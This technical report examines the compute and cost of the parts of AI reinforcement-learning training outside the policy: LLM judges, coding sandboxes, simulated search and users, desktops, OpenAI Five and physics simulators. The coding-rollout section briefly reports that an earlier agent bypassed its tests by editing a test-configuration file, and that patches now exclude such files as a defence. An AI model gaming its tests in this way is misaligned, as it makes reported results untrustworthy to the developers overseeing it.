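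*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends judging to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. Generative reward models score qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, and these scores supplement rewards from checkable results. The developers use several alternative rubrics to make the reward harder to exploit. For visual puzzles, the older K2 model checks the answers. The report's section on reinforcement learning does not give the judges' sizes, the number of calls per response or the cost, although K2 is a known model.

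DeepSeek went further and dropped reward models that output a single number. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself judges responses to tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. Q therefore equals P, which is 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion for the larger model. When DeepSeek also trains on the judgments, each judgment token takes 6P in the learner on top of the 2P to generate it. The description gives no figures for the number of judge calls, verdict lengths or compute.

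A policy that judges its own responses could save compute by reusing the results it stored while writing them, whereas a separate judge has to process each response from the start. The main model in DeepSeek's chatbot reuses its stored results for small jobs such as writing a title, which previously went to a separate small model. If judging worked the same way, the 4,000 shared tokens in the worked case would need no further compute, and the judge's share would be 38%. DeepSeek does not say whether it reuses stored results for judging in training.

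*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation. For chat and role-playing, GLM-5's criteria cover qualities such as creativity and consistency in long dialogues. According to the survey, such practices are often only partly documented.

### Measured time and cost

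The best measurements come from small research runs.

| Run | What the developers measured | Judge's part |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* | 135.5 seconds per step with the judge, 110.5 without | 18% of step time |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | 85 of 413 seconds per step | 21% of step time |
| *JURY-RL*, comparison run with a judge | About 180 seconds per step, 100 of them for training | 44% of step time |
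| *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents* | 58.5 GPU-hours with the judge, 35.2 without | 40% of GPU-hours |
| *DecomposeRL* | 240 GPU-hours, half of them on the judge's GPU | 50% of GPU-hours |

The cleanest comparison is in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice for 312 steps on the same hardware and changed only whether the judge's reward was active. Judging added 2 hours 10 minutes to a run of 9.6 hours. Each call took 5 to 7 seconds, but the judge shared GPUs with the policy, and much of its work ran at the same time as the policy's. In another version, the judge filtered training examples beforehand, and judging took 5 hours 50 minutes of the total of about 8 hours.

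The measured overhead of a judge depends on the unit. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GPT-oss-120B judged each round of an agent's search. Training took 11.7 hours instead of 8.8, which the paper describes as a 33% increase in time. But the judge also needed a fifth GPU, so GPU-hours rose by 66%. About half of that increase came from the judge's GPU, and the rest from the other four running for longer. The judge's share of FLOPs was probably much lower than its share of GPU-hours, because GPT-oss-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for each token, fewer than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

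Similarly, *DecomposeRL* (2026) used one H100 GPU to train a policy to ask useful questions about a claim and another to run a 32-billion-parameter judge, and the run took 120 hours. It then replaced the judge with eight small networks of 400 million parameters each. Training and judging together now took 48 hours on one GPU, and accuracy fell by about half a point to one point. If the training work was the same in both runs, the policy's GPU must have been idle for at least 60% of the first, presumably waiting for the judge. Training the small networks took another 24 GPU-hours, so the replacement reduced the total from 240 GPU-hours to 72 even for a single run.

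*JURY-RL* (2026) compares a method that checks proofs by program with a 72-billion-parameter judge that gives four votes. The paper reports that each step takes about 100 seconds for training alone and 180 with the judge, so judging takes about 80 seconds.

The run in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* is an extreme case, because judging is only one part of computing the reward. A small model learns to write short concepts that help a larger system solve a problem. To score eight sets of concepts, a frozen model writes 1,024 answers and a judge marks them in 1,024 calls. Writing the answers took about 300 seconds and judging them took 85, while the model in training took 18 seconds to generate its concepts and 10 to update. A count of 6PD would cover only the update, which is about 2% of the step's time.

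These runs all use small policies, so they overstate the share the same judge would take when training a frontier model. Judging has still been a problem for larger developers. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains agents across many kinds of task, names computing rewards with language models a primary bottleneck as this kind of training grows. Its system also calls a judge whenever a rule-based check fails to run, so it does some judging even on tasks that are supposed to need none. *SeekJudge* attributes most of the training time outside the policy and the environment to waiting for verdicts. Starting to judge before a rollout finishes can overlap that wait with the rollout, but it doesn't reduce the compute.

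### Why judging is hard to see from outside

Judges often run on different machines from the policy. *Rubric-Grounded RL* sends its judge calls to remote servers through several parallel workers, and those calls take most of the time in each step. A count of the policy's GPUs misses those servers. Even the developer may not have a separate figure for them, because the same servers can handle judge calls for several training runs, along with evaluations and ordinary use. Dividing up the GPU-hours then requires a log of which tokens belonged to which run.

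When the policy judges its own outputs, whether a compute estimate includes the judging depends on how the estimate is made. Moonshot alternated generation and learning on the same machines when training K2. If its judge calls also ran there, total GPU-hours would include them. An estimate based on the model's size and the number of rollout tokens would miss them, because the verdicts are extra tokens outside the rollout count.

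The compute of judges run by another company is even harder to count. Gunjal and colleagues paid OpenAI for gpt-4o-mini's judgments while their policy trained on eight H100 GPUs, and *Rubrics on Trial* uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. *Autorubric* (2026) used Google's gemini-3-flash-preview and reports a cost of about $12 for 50 training steps. The run went through about 320 prompts five times, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, so judging all the responses to a prompt cost less than one cent per pass.

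A bill like this shows the cost of judging, but converting it into FLOP requires the judge's size, which OpenAI and Google do not publish for these models. The developer knows k and the token counts, while the seller knows Q but has no reason to know that the requests come from a training run. In the worked case, a judge between a tenth and ten times the size of the policy could take 8% to 97% of the total, depending on size and caching. The developer would therefore need the seller's help to put an accurate number in the grading line, whatever rule applies to bought-in services.

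## Tests, proof checkers and code sandboxes

When fixed rules can decide whether a result is right, the developer can use a verifier instead of a judge. A check can take from a fraction of a second to many minutes on an ordinary processor. Coding tasks also use processors before grading starts, because the policy runs commands in a sandbox throughout the rollout. The sandbox usually reserves far more processor time than those commands use.

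### From answer matching to proof checking

The simplest verifiers compare a final answer with a reference answer. They find the answer in the response, convert it to a standard form so that 0.5 matches 1/2, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Even millions of these checks use little compute. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers had taken 10 milliseconds to check, checking would have used about 15 vCPU-hours in a run that used about 101,000 GPU-hours.

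A compiler, which translates source code into a program that can run, can also act as a verifier because it rejects code with syntax errors. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so test suites run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

*SANDMAN* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon built to train coding agents. Before training on a task, the system runs the task's tests twice on a known correct solution, which should pass, and twice on an empty one, which should fail. These checks took 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, so a single test run took at most about one to two minutes, including starting the sandbox. If each of R1-Zero's answers had needed a one-minute test run on two cores, checking them all would have reserved about 177,000 vCPU-hours.

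Proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The policy writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This gives much stronger evidence than a test suite, which covers only the cases someone thought to include, but someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Processor time varies widely between proofs, because a single line can make Lean search for the proof of a step, and Lean also has to load the mathematical library that the proof uses. Developers therefore set a time limit and normally treat a proof that exceeds it as a failure.

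Developers rarely publish how much processor time a single Lean check or answer match takes. Gao and colleagues describe rule-based and code-based rewards only as small loads that arrive in bursts.

The same code can also pass a test suite under some conditions and fail it under others. Yan and colleagues ran the correct solutions to 500 bug-fixing tasks under different limits on cores, memory and network access. The results were stable for 481 tasks and varied with the conditions for 15. Eleven of those 15 depended on internet access and the other four on the number of cores. In a larger set, 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 GiB (about 8.6 billion bytes) and passed with 16 GiB. Reserving too few resources can therefore give the policy the wrong reward, which is a good reason to reserve more than a typical task needs.

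Some test suites are also too easy to pass. For two of the 500 tasks, the official tests accepted an empty solution. In one group of Amazon's runs, stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the passing solutions on those two tasks. Running a second test suite catches some of these wrong passes but uses more processor time.

### One coding rollout from start to finish

Each of Amazon's coding tasks has a bug report, the code repository as it was before the fix, and a set of tests. A task image packages the repository with the system files and libraries it needs, so every sandbox for the task starts out identical.

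To begin a rollout, the trainer requests a sandbox with a set number of cores and amount of memory from Kubernetes, software that places containers on the machines of a cluster. Kubernetes checks the request, picks a machine and assigns a network address. The machine downloads the container image unless it already has a copy on its disk. For images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, creating a sandbox typically took 17.4 seconds with a download and 4.1 seconds without one.

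The policy reads the bug report and writes a command, such as one that searches the repository for a function. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output as text, and the policy writes its next command. Amazon's service keeps one command shell open for the whole rollout, so files, the working directory and background programs carry over from one command to the next. The sandbox therefore has to stay in place while the policy generates. A command that did nothing typically returned in 2 milliseconds, so sending a command takes almost no time.

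When the policy stops, the trainer compares the repository with its original state and saves the differences as a patch. The patch leaves out files that configure the tests, because an earlier agent used such a file to bypass the tests.

The trainer then starts a grading sandbox from the same image, applies the patch, restores the official tests and runs them for up to 30 minutes. Nothing else the policy did in the rollout sandbox can affect the result. The test result becomes the reward, and the trainer deletes both sandboxes.

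In the production runs, the trainer deleted the rollout sandbox before grading. Amazon's newer version keeps it until grading ends, which reserves more processor time for the same commands and tests. Deletion can also fail. In a stress test of an early version, cancelled requests left sandboxes running that no agent was using, and 5,904 remained until the final clean-up.

### What Amazon's sandboxes reserved and used

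Yan and colleagues report on 122 runs over two weeks that trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with GRPO and eight rollouts per task. Most runs used 16 B200 GPUs, half for the learner and half for generation, but one group of 35 runs used 64 GPUs each. The 122 runs used about 21,407 GPU-hours and created 3.13 million sandboxes, or 146 per GPU-hour. About 1.24 million sandboxes were for rollouts and 1.89 million were for grading. There were more for grading because some rollouts were graded twice.

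Each sandbox normally reserved 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory. In three of the four groups of runs, the rollouts total 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, so each GPU had that many sandboxes open on average. The fourth group needed up to 1,728 rollouts at once on up to 432 GPUs, a ratio of four.

In sampled rollouts from two of the groups, these sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model to generate its next action. A separate sample of 198 sandboxes, which also covered Amazon's other users, used 10.5% of the CPU capacity and 1.9% of the memory they requested. The two samples are reasonably consistent, because if commands run for the remaining 9% to 26% of the time and keep one of the two cores busy, average CPU use should be between 4.5% and 13%.

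The table shows four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How to count it | Amazon's runs, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours each sandbox exists, added up | 3.30–3.75 sandbox-hours |
| Cores reserved | Elapsed time × 2 vCPUs | 6.6–7.5 vCPU-hours |
| Cores busy | Time the cores spend running instructions | About 0.7–0.8 vCPU-hours |
| Memory held | Elapsed time × 8 GiB | 26–30 GiB-hours |

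The figure for busy cores is based on the assumption that the 10.5% from the separate sample also applies to these runs. If so, a count of reserved vCPU-hours is more than nine times the processor work that the sandboxes did. Both measures are legitimate, because other jobs on Amazon's cluster cannot use the cores reserved for sandboxes, even when those cores are idle.

The same gap can appear on accelerators. Gao and colleagues set aside four GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that it used 7.4% of their capacity on average.

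### From sandbox-hours to a share of the GPU bill

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. They start from Amazon's public on-demand prices. A machine with eight B200 GPUs costs $160.645 an hour, or $20.08 per GPU, and a machine with 96 vCPUs and 192 GiB of memory costs $4.752 an hour.

A sandbox reserves 2 of the 96 vCPUs, which is 1/48 of the machine and costs $0.099 an hour. It also reserves 8 of the 192 GiB, which is 1/24 of the machine and costs $0.198 an hour. The answer depends on which share the developer pays for:

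- by cores: 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours × $0.099 = $0.33 to $0.37 per GPU-hour, or 1.6% to 1.8% of the GPU price
- by memory: 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours × $0.198 = $0.65 to $0.74 per GPU-hour, or 3.3% to 3.7%

Repeated test runs and evaluations add another 2% to 7% to the sandbox estimate. Raising its low end by 2% and its high end by 7% gives the range of 1.7% to 4.0%.

The upper end is probably closer for this type of machine, because in practice it has enough cores for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. If a developer rented machines only for sandboxes and put 21 on each, the cost before the extra runs would be 3.7% to 4.2% of the GPU price. Amazon's cluster also runs other jobs, which can use the leftover cores, and it has machines with twice as much memory per core.

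The estimate counts only the part of each machine that the sandboxes reserved, so it leaves out empty machines. The omission could matter because demand came in bursts. One group of runs created an average of 1.8 sandboxes per second, but 132 in its busiest second.

Reserved capacity also depends on how the developer prepares for those bursts. Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the service kept grading sandboxes started and ready, a method called prewarming. This cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but raised the reserved total from 825 to 2,024 vCPU-hours, by an average factor of 2.46. After the first step, training was not clearly faster. At that ratio, the sandbox share of the GPU price would rise from 1.7–4.0% to roughly 4–10%.

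Assuming the runs with and without prewarming in the same experiment processed equal numbers of rollouts, those without it reserved about 0.11 vCPU-hours per rollout, including grading. This is equivalent to holding a two-core sandbox for about 3.4 minutes.

### Time that GPUs spend waiting for sandboxes

Sandboxes can slow training even when they cost little. In three groups of Amazon's runs, the learner spent 65% to 78% of its step time waiting for finished rollouts. Yan and colleagues traced what the rollout that ended each wait had been doing, across 3,734 steps. Starting rollout sandboxes accounted for at most 0.9% of step time, and starting grading sandboxes on demand accounted for 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8% to 11% with one test suite, and 38% in a group of runs that used up to two. Faster tests might save less time than that, because the learner might then wait for a different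 rollout.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the infrastructure tax as latency from the system that runs the environment, excluding model and reward computation. The tax includes the time before the first command can run, the delay on each command, and the delay from the coordinating software. Sandbox start-up matters most for short rollouts. Using Amazon's figure of 17.4 seconds, start-up adds 3.5 seconds per command to a rollout with five commands, but only 0.35 seconds per command to one with 50.

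This definition of the tax excludes tests, which are a large part of what sandboxes do, because tests compute the reward. On Amazon's learner, they took far more time than starting rollout sandboxes. The tax also measures elapsed time, not how many cores were reserved or busy. Yan and colleagues recommend keeping prewarmed sandboxes close to where rollouts need them, but their own experiment suggests that a developer should check whether this speeds up training before paying for the extra capacity.

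Delays are much worse when sandboxes fail to start. In Gao and colleagues' bug-fixing runs, starting environments took 78% of the rollout time in steps with time-outs. These steps lasted about two and a half minutes longer than normal ones, so each occupied the 32 GPUs for an extra 1.3 GPU-hours. Start-up is slow mainly because many simultaneous image downloads can fill the network and because starting containers uses processor time and disk access on the host machines. Part of the delay is therefore waiting, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the processors worked.

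Gao and colleagues saw similar failures in 7 of 60 steps of a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs. They added an internal copy of the image registry and a shared cache between the registry and the machines. After that, more than 99.99% of environments started successfully, and a similar share started within a minute.

Their system can also start more environments than it needs and stop the slowest once it has enough finished rollouts. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times faster on a maths task with tools. The discarded rollouts still used GPU time for generation and processor time for their environments, so a full count of training compute should include them.

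Yan and colleagues recorded how much GPU time sandbox problems wasted. In the 122 runs, the problems with a recorded loss wasted at most 324 to 473 GPU-hours (1.5% to 2.2% of the total), depending on the estimation method. That is similar to the estimated cost of the sandboxes themselves. A single evaluation outside those runs may have wasted up to 1,145 GPU-hours because it requested sandboxes too quickly and overloaded a service shared with other jobs.

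### When memory runs out before cores

*Venus RL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes production agent training that ran each sandbox as a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. Over three months, sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs. The sandboxes on a machine used only about 8% of its memory on average.

Their typical machine has 128 vCPUs and 400 GiB of memory available for sandboxes, and each sandbox requests 2 vCPUs and 4 GiB. Memory therefore limits the machine to 100 sandboxes, since no more can start once all of it is reserved. Together these sandboxes request 200 vCPUs, 1.56 times as many as the machine has, but this causes little trouble because they can share cores and slow down slightly when the cores are busy.

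Zhang and colleagues' VenusRL system admits new sandboxes based on the memory in use instead of the amount requested. This raised the number of sandboxes a machine could hold from 100 to 743. Sandboxes that start from the same image also hold many identical blocks of memory, so VenusRL keeps one copy of each block and makes a separate copy only when a sandbox changes it. This raised the number to 905. If the price of a machine stays the same, the cost per sandbox falls by 1 − 100/905, or 89%, the largest saving that Zhang and colleagues report. All the sandboxes in this test came from one template, so a machine running many different tasks would probably hold fewer.

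Packing sandboxes this tightly is risky because many might need more memory at the same moment. When a machine runs out of memory, VenusRL pauses its sandboxes and moves the largest to another machine, which takes about 2.7 seconds.

Pausing every sandbox while the model generates can be slow, though it seems simpler. With 128 sandboxes on the standard system that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, pausing took 4.9 seconds on average and resuming took 1.7 seconds. With 512 sandboxes, pausing took 52 seconds and resuming took 36 seconds. At those speeds, pausing between commands could easily take longer than the wait for the model.

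VenusRL also makes reserved vCPU-hours harder to define. Its 905 sandboxes request a total of 1,810 vCPUs on a machine that has 128. A developer who counts requests would report 14 times as many vCPU-hours for the same work as one who counts the machine's vCPUs. On Amazon's cluster the two counts are much closer, because each sandbox gets the full amount it requests. Any figure in vCPU-hours therefore needs a note on which method the developer used.

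Too few sandboxes can also leave GPUs without enough work. In one test with 32 GPUs, limiting VenusRL to 320 sandboxes cut training throughput to 81% of its normal level, and a limit of 256 cut it to 51%.

### Why the shares differ

The published percentages look inconsistent because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Sandbox cost, compared with GPU cost | 1.7–4.0% |
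| Yan and colleagues | Running tests, as a share of the learner's step time | 8–11% with one suite, 38% with up to two |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sandbox cost, as a share of costs other than GPUs | More than 60% |
| Gao and colleagues | Starting environments, as a share of step time | 15% |
| Gao and colleagues | Starting environments, as a share of rollout time in steps with time-outs | 78% |

The 60% and the 4% can both be right, because the 60% is a share of non-GPU costs. If a developer's non-GPU costs are 5% of its GPU costs, sandboxes cost 3% as much as the GPUs. If they are 50%, sandboxes cost 30% as much. Zhang and colleagues' figure makes sandboxes the largest non-GPU expense, but it doesn't measure their cost relative to GPUs.

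The type of task determines how large the sandboxes are and how long they last. Amazon reached its highest count, 11,858 sandboxes at once, with sandboxes that reserved only 0.1 vCPU and 128 MiB of memory each. Together they reserved about 1,190 vCPUs, the same as 593 of the coding sandboxes, so the number of sandboxes alone is a poor guide to processor use.

Developers also choose how many rollouts to keep running for each GPU, and running more directly raises the sandbox share. Amazon's production runs had about four per GPU and its prewarming experiment had eight, with the same model and sandbox size. VenusRL was already short of sandboxes at ten per GPU. At Amazon's prices, ten coding sandboxes per GPU would cost 4.9% of the GPU price if priced by cores and 9.9% if priced by memory.

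The share normally falls as models get larger, because each token takes more GPU time while the commands and tests stay the same. If a model needed ten times as many GPUs to generate the same rollouts at the same speed, Amazon's 1.7–4.0% would fall to 0.2–0.4%. If generation also became slower, the sandboxes would wait longer and the share would fall by less.

The sandbox share depends just as much on prices. Amazon's estimate uses a public price of about $20 per GPU-hour. A developer who paid $5 per GPU-hour, and the same processor price as in Amazon's estimate, would get a sandbox share of about 7% to 16% for the same work.

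### Sandboxes at larger developers

Developers of larger models also run their own sandbox systems. Moonshot used Kubernetes to train Kimi K2. According to Yan and colleagues, it then built AgentENV for Kimi K3, which runs sandboxes as microVMs. MicroVMs isolate code better than containers, which share the kernel of the machine they run on, and can start very quickly from snapshots. In Yan and colleagues' tests, one microVM system restored a small sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while Amazon's service took about 2.2 seconds to create a somewhat larger container. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a microVM's resources are set for the machine as a whole, so they are harder to adjust while the sandbox runs. Yan and colleagues also list GLM-5 among the projects whose training systems handle environment failures.

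DeepSeek's system, DSec, operates on a much larger scale. DeepSeek built it while moving from V3 to V4, as the number and variety of its environments grew. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports demand for millions of simultaneous sandboxes during V4.1's training. DSec divides the machines into groups so that no central program has to coordinate every sandbox. It allows its records of where sandboxes are to be briefly out of date, as long as each machine enforces its own safety limits. It also has a separate class for work that needs a quick response. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, and Yan and colleagues note that it manages several kinds of sandbox.

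The number of processors needed to run a million sandboxes depends heavily on how the sandboxes share memory. At Amazon's 8 GiB per sandbox, a machine with 192 GiB of memory holds 21, so a million would need about 48,000 such machines. At the density VenusRL reached, about 1,100 of Zhang and colleagues' larger machines would be enough.

The scale also suggests that DeepSeek ran many more sandboxes per GPU than Amazon. At Amazon's ratio of four, a million sandboxes would serve 250,000 GPUs, and DeepSeek probably trained V4.1 on far fewer. If so, sandboxes could take a larger share of DeepSeek's costs than of Amazon's, unless DeepSeek's sandboxes are much smaller or more of them fit on each machine. DeepSeek says the number of sandboxes each machine can hold is one of its main bottlenecks.

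## Search tools, simulated users, games and physics simulators

Coding sandboxes run on CPUs, but other environments can run almost anywhere. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent for web research. The agent's page-reading tool runs in a container on CPUs and uses an outside service, the Jina Reader API, to fetch the page as text. A separate language model on accelerators then picks out the relevant parts for the policy. The developer could move any of these steps, for example by fetching pages with its own browser or buying the summaries from another company. The policy would receive much the same text, but the run's FLOP total would change.

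### Paid search and other outside services

A search agent writes a query, reads the results, then searches again or answers. According to *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), most earlier projects searched a fixed local collection of text such as Wikipedia, which the developer can host on its own machines. Others sent every query to a commercial search engine during training.

A developer using a commercial search engine sees the number of queries and the price. The compute behind a result depends on the engine's index, its ranking software and how often it can reuse stored results, which only the search company knows. A commercial judge's bill includes token counts, which the developer could combine with an estimate of the judge's size to estimate the compute. A search bill has no comparable figure, so the ledger's accelerator line for search stays blank.

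The results also affect compute on the developer's side. *AgentCPM-Explore* caps a fetched page at 95,000 tokens and uses a 4-billion-parameter model to summarise pages, the same size as the policy. Summarising a page of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 4 billion × 10,000 = 8.0 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the summary has 1,000 tokens, the policy's generation and learner passes over the summary take 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP. So the environment uses 2.5 times as much compute on that page as the policy does, and 24 times as much if the page reaches the cap.

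Outside services also fail, which wastes compute. In *AgentCPM-Explore*, requests to the tool servers time out after 120 seconds, and the system retries searches up to three times. Rerouting traffic between regions raised the success rate of cross-border requests from about 70% to over 95%. If a rollout fails because of a time-out or server error, the system drops it or gives it a neutral reward, because a penalty could teach the policy to avoid correct steps. The rollout's compute counts toward the total in either case.

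Slow tools can also leave GPUs idle. *AgentCPM-Explore* describes a training system that runs enough rollouts to keep the GPUs occupied while some wait for tools. Average GPU utilisation was 93.2%, compared with 45.2% for veRL, a widely used alternative. The paper attributes the gain to less waiting, since individual calculations were no faster. Monitoring software usually counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running anything, so neither figure is the U in the hardware formula, which is a fraction of peak speed.

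### A language model in place of a search engine

Sun and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that writes the search results. To train it, they had a model answer questions using a real search engine and had a judge label each returned document as useful or noisy. They then fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to write either kind of document on request. For each query, the simulator's prompt includes the question the policy is working on, its correct answer, and an instruction to write five documents of about 30 words each.

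Most of the documents are useful early in training, and the share of noisy ones then rises. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the chance of noisy results rose from 0% to 75%. All tests of the finished policies used real Google results.

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of a 12-hour run with about 64,000 queries. The Google price comes from SerpAPI, a company that sells access to Google's results, and the GPU price comes from Amazon. The score in the table is the percentage of questions that a trained 3-billion-parameter policy answered exactly right, averaged over seven tests. The last column assumes that the simulator processes 350 tokens per query, a rough count of the prompt and the five documents.

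| Source of search results | Score | Estimated cost | FLOP visible to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.81 | $586.70 | None |
| Simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.47 | $17.70 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.53 | $35.40 | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.47 | $70.80 | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The cost estimates are based on A100 GPUs at about $1.48 an hour and a 7-billion-parameter policy, but the experiments ran on H20s and the scores come from a smaller policy. The estimates exclude fine-tuning the simulator and the real searches and judging needed to produce its training data. The Google estimate may also be too low. The run has 64 questions × 5 rollouts × 200 steps = 64,000 rollouts, so the estimate covers only one query per rollout, while the sample rollouts in the paper include two searches. At two queries each, the Google bill would be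 about $1,170, and the GPU cost would stay the same as long as the simulator kept up. Even at one query each, Google costs eight times as much as the largest simulator, so the omissions probably don't reverse the result for a developer who reuses the simulator.

The policies trained with the two larger simulators scored 0.7 and 1.7 points higher than the one trained with Google, too small a gap to show that simulated search is better. The smallest simulator's policy scored 2.3 points lower. For these question-answering tests, then, the training signal was about the same whether the search results came from Google or from a simulator running on a local GPU.

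That may not hold for other tasks. The simulator needs the correct answer in its prompt, so the method only works where the developer already has it. The simulated documents can also contain errors. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one result correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, who won, third. Training a policy to judge which sources are reliable would probably require the real web.

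The simulator's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. If each rollout has 1,000 tokens and the policy has 7 billion parameters, generation and the learner's forward and backward passes take 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per rollout. One query to a 14-billion-parameter simulator adds 9.8 × 10¹² FLOP, or 15% of the total. But Sun and colleagues gave the simulator and the policy four GPUs each, so the simulator accounted for half of the GPU-hours.

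The hardware formula would overstate the simulator's compute by a factor of about 26 if we assumed 30% utilisation, as for a large pretraining run. Four A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, could perform 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 12 hours, and the simulator would need about 1% of that. Sun and colleagues note that the simulator's GPUs are busy during rollouts and mostly idle while the learner updates the policy, and suggest sharing one simulator between several training runs.

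Documents from either source also add to the learner's compute. The learner excludes document tokens from the loss because the policy did not generate them, but it still processes them as context for the tokens the policy did generate. D in 6PD should therefore include them.

### Simulated users and tools

Some tasks need a user for the policy to talk to. A policy being trained for customer service, for example, has to ask for an order number and deal with a customer who changes their mind. Having people play the customer for millions of rollouts would be slow and expensive, so developers can prompt a language model to do it. The prompt gives the model a goal and some facts, and at each turn the model reads the conversation and writes the customer's next message.

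Suppose a conversation has ten turns, with 100 tokens from the simulated user and 300 from the policy in each, or 4,000 tokens in total. If the two models are the same size and both keep their earlier results in memory, the user model processes each token about once:

- generation and the learner's forward and backward pass: 8P × 4,000 = 32,000P
- simulated user: 2P × 4,000 = 8,000P

The simulated user takes 20% of the compute, the same share as a reward model of the policy's size. If both models reprocess the whole conversation at every turn, the share rises to 36%. If both cache earlier turns but the user model is ten times the size of the policy, the share is 71%.

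Developers can simulate tools in the same way, using a language model to write the replies that a weather service or booking system would give. They then do not need an account with the service or a working copy of it. This works well for simple lookups. A booking system is harder to simulate because the model has to keep track of which seats the policy has already taken, which an ordinary program does reliably with almost no compute.

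When a simulated user or tool is a commercial model, the developer can't calculate its FLOP, as with a commercial judge.

### Desktops and browsers

Agents that operate a computer need an environment with a screen. Each rollout gets its own virtual machine or container, which runs an operating system, a browser and other programs. The policy sends a click or some typing, and the machine carries it out and returns a screenshot. The programs run on CPUs, and either a CPU or a GPU can draw the screen. If the task uses a live website, that site's servers do part of the computation.

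Like a coding sandbox, a desktop has to stay open for the whole rollout, but it normally needs more memory. *AgentCPM-Explore* gives 4 cores and 16 GB as an example limit for one of its tool containers. If each desktop reserved that much and each GPU had four desktops open, the desktops would cost 3.9% of the GPU price counted by cores, or 7.9% counted by memory, at Amazon's prices from the previous section. Tool containers can cost less per rollout because many rollouts can share one search container, whereas two agents can't share a desktop.

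Screenshots can affect the policy's compute more than the desktops affect the processor bill. Suppose a rollout has 50 actions, and for each one the policy writes 100 tokens and receives a screenshot of 1,000 tokens. Screenshots then make up 50,000 of the rollout's 55,000 tokens, and generation and learning take eleven times as much compute as they would for the policy's own text. Using a text description of the page instead might reduce this, at the risk of leaving out something a person would see.

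### OpenAI Five

OpenAI also had to choose whether to render the screen when it trained OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the compute many times over. They instead gave the policy about 16,000 values describing the state of the game.

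During training, CPUs ran the games, mostly with the policy playing against itself. At every step they sent the game state to a pool of GPUs, which ran the policy on batches of about 60 and returned the chosen actions. A separate pool of GPUs updated the policy. The games ran at about half normal speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

| Job | Hardware | Number in use | Share of cost | In the published compute figure? |
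|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | GPUs | 480–1,536 | About 30% | Yes |
| Choosing actions | GPUs | 500–1,440 | About 30% | No |
| Running the game | CPUs | 80,000–172,800 | About 30% | No |
| Coordination, evaluation and other overhead | Mixed | – | About 10% | No |

Berner and colleagues published a figure of 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, calculated from the number of learning steps, the number of GPUs and the operations each GPU performed per step. The figure covers only learning, which they warn was a relatively small part of the total compute budget. It also excludes failed experiments and the compute used before they last restarted from scratch.

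By the ratio in the architecture formula, a forward pass takes a third as many FLOP as the learner's forward and backward pass. If the learner used each step of play about once, choosing actions added roughly 260 petaflop/s-days, raising the FLOP total by a third. However, the GPUs that chose actions cost about as much as the learner's GPUs.

Some of that work was arguably part of the environment. In 20% of games, the policy played against an older version of itself. The older version's parameters were fixed, so it had the same role as a simulated user. If those games were as long as the others, fixed opponents made about a tenth of the forward passes.

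In Rerun, a later OpenAI run, 51,200 CPUs served 1,024 GPUs, or 50 per GPU. Amazon's coding runs reserved about 7 vCPUs per GPU. The policy's size explains much of the difference. OpenAI Five had 159 million parameters, so one decision by one hero took about 0.3 billion FLOP. A 7-billion-parameter language model uses 14 billion FLOP to write one token. A small policy makes decisions quickly, so many games must run at once to keep a GPU busy.

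### Physics on processors and on GPUs

Robot training uses simulators because real robots are slow and break. A robot simulator normally has a physics engine, which works out how objects move and touch, and a rendering engine, which produces the robot's camera images. *EBRL* (Mi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists where common simulators run each part.

| Simulator or benchmark | Physics | Images |
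|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, RoboCasa | CPU | GPU |
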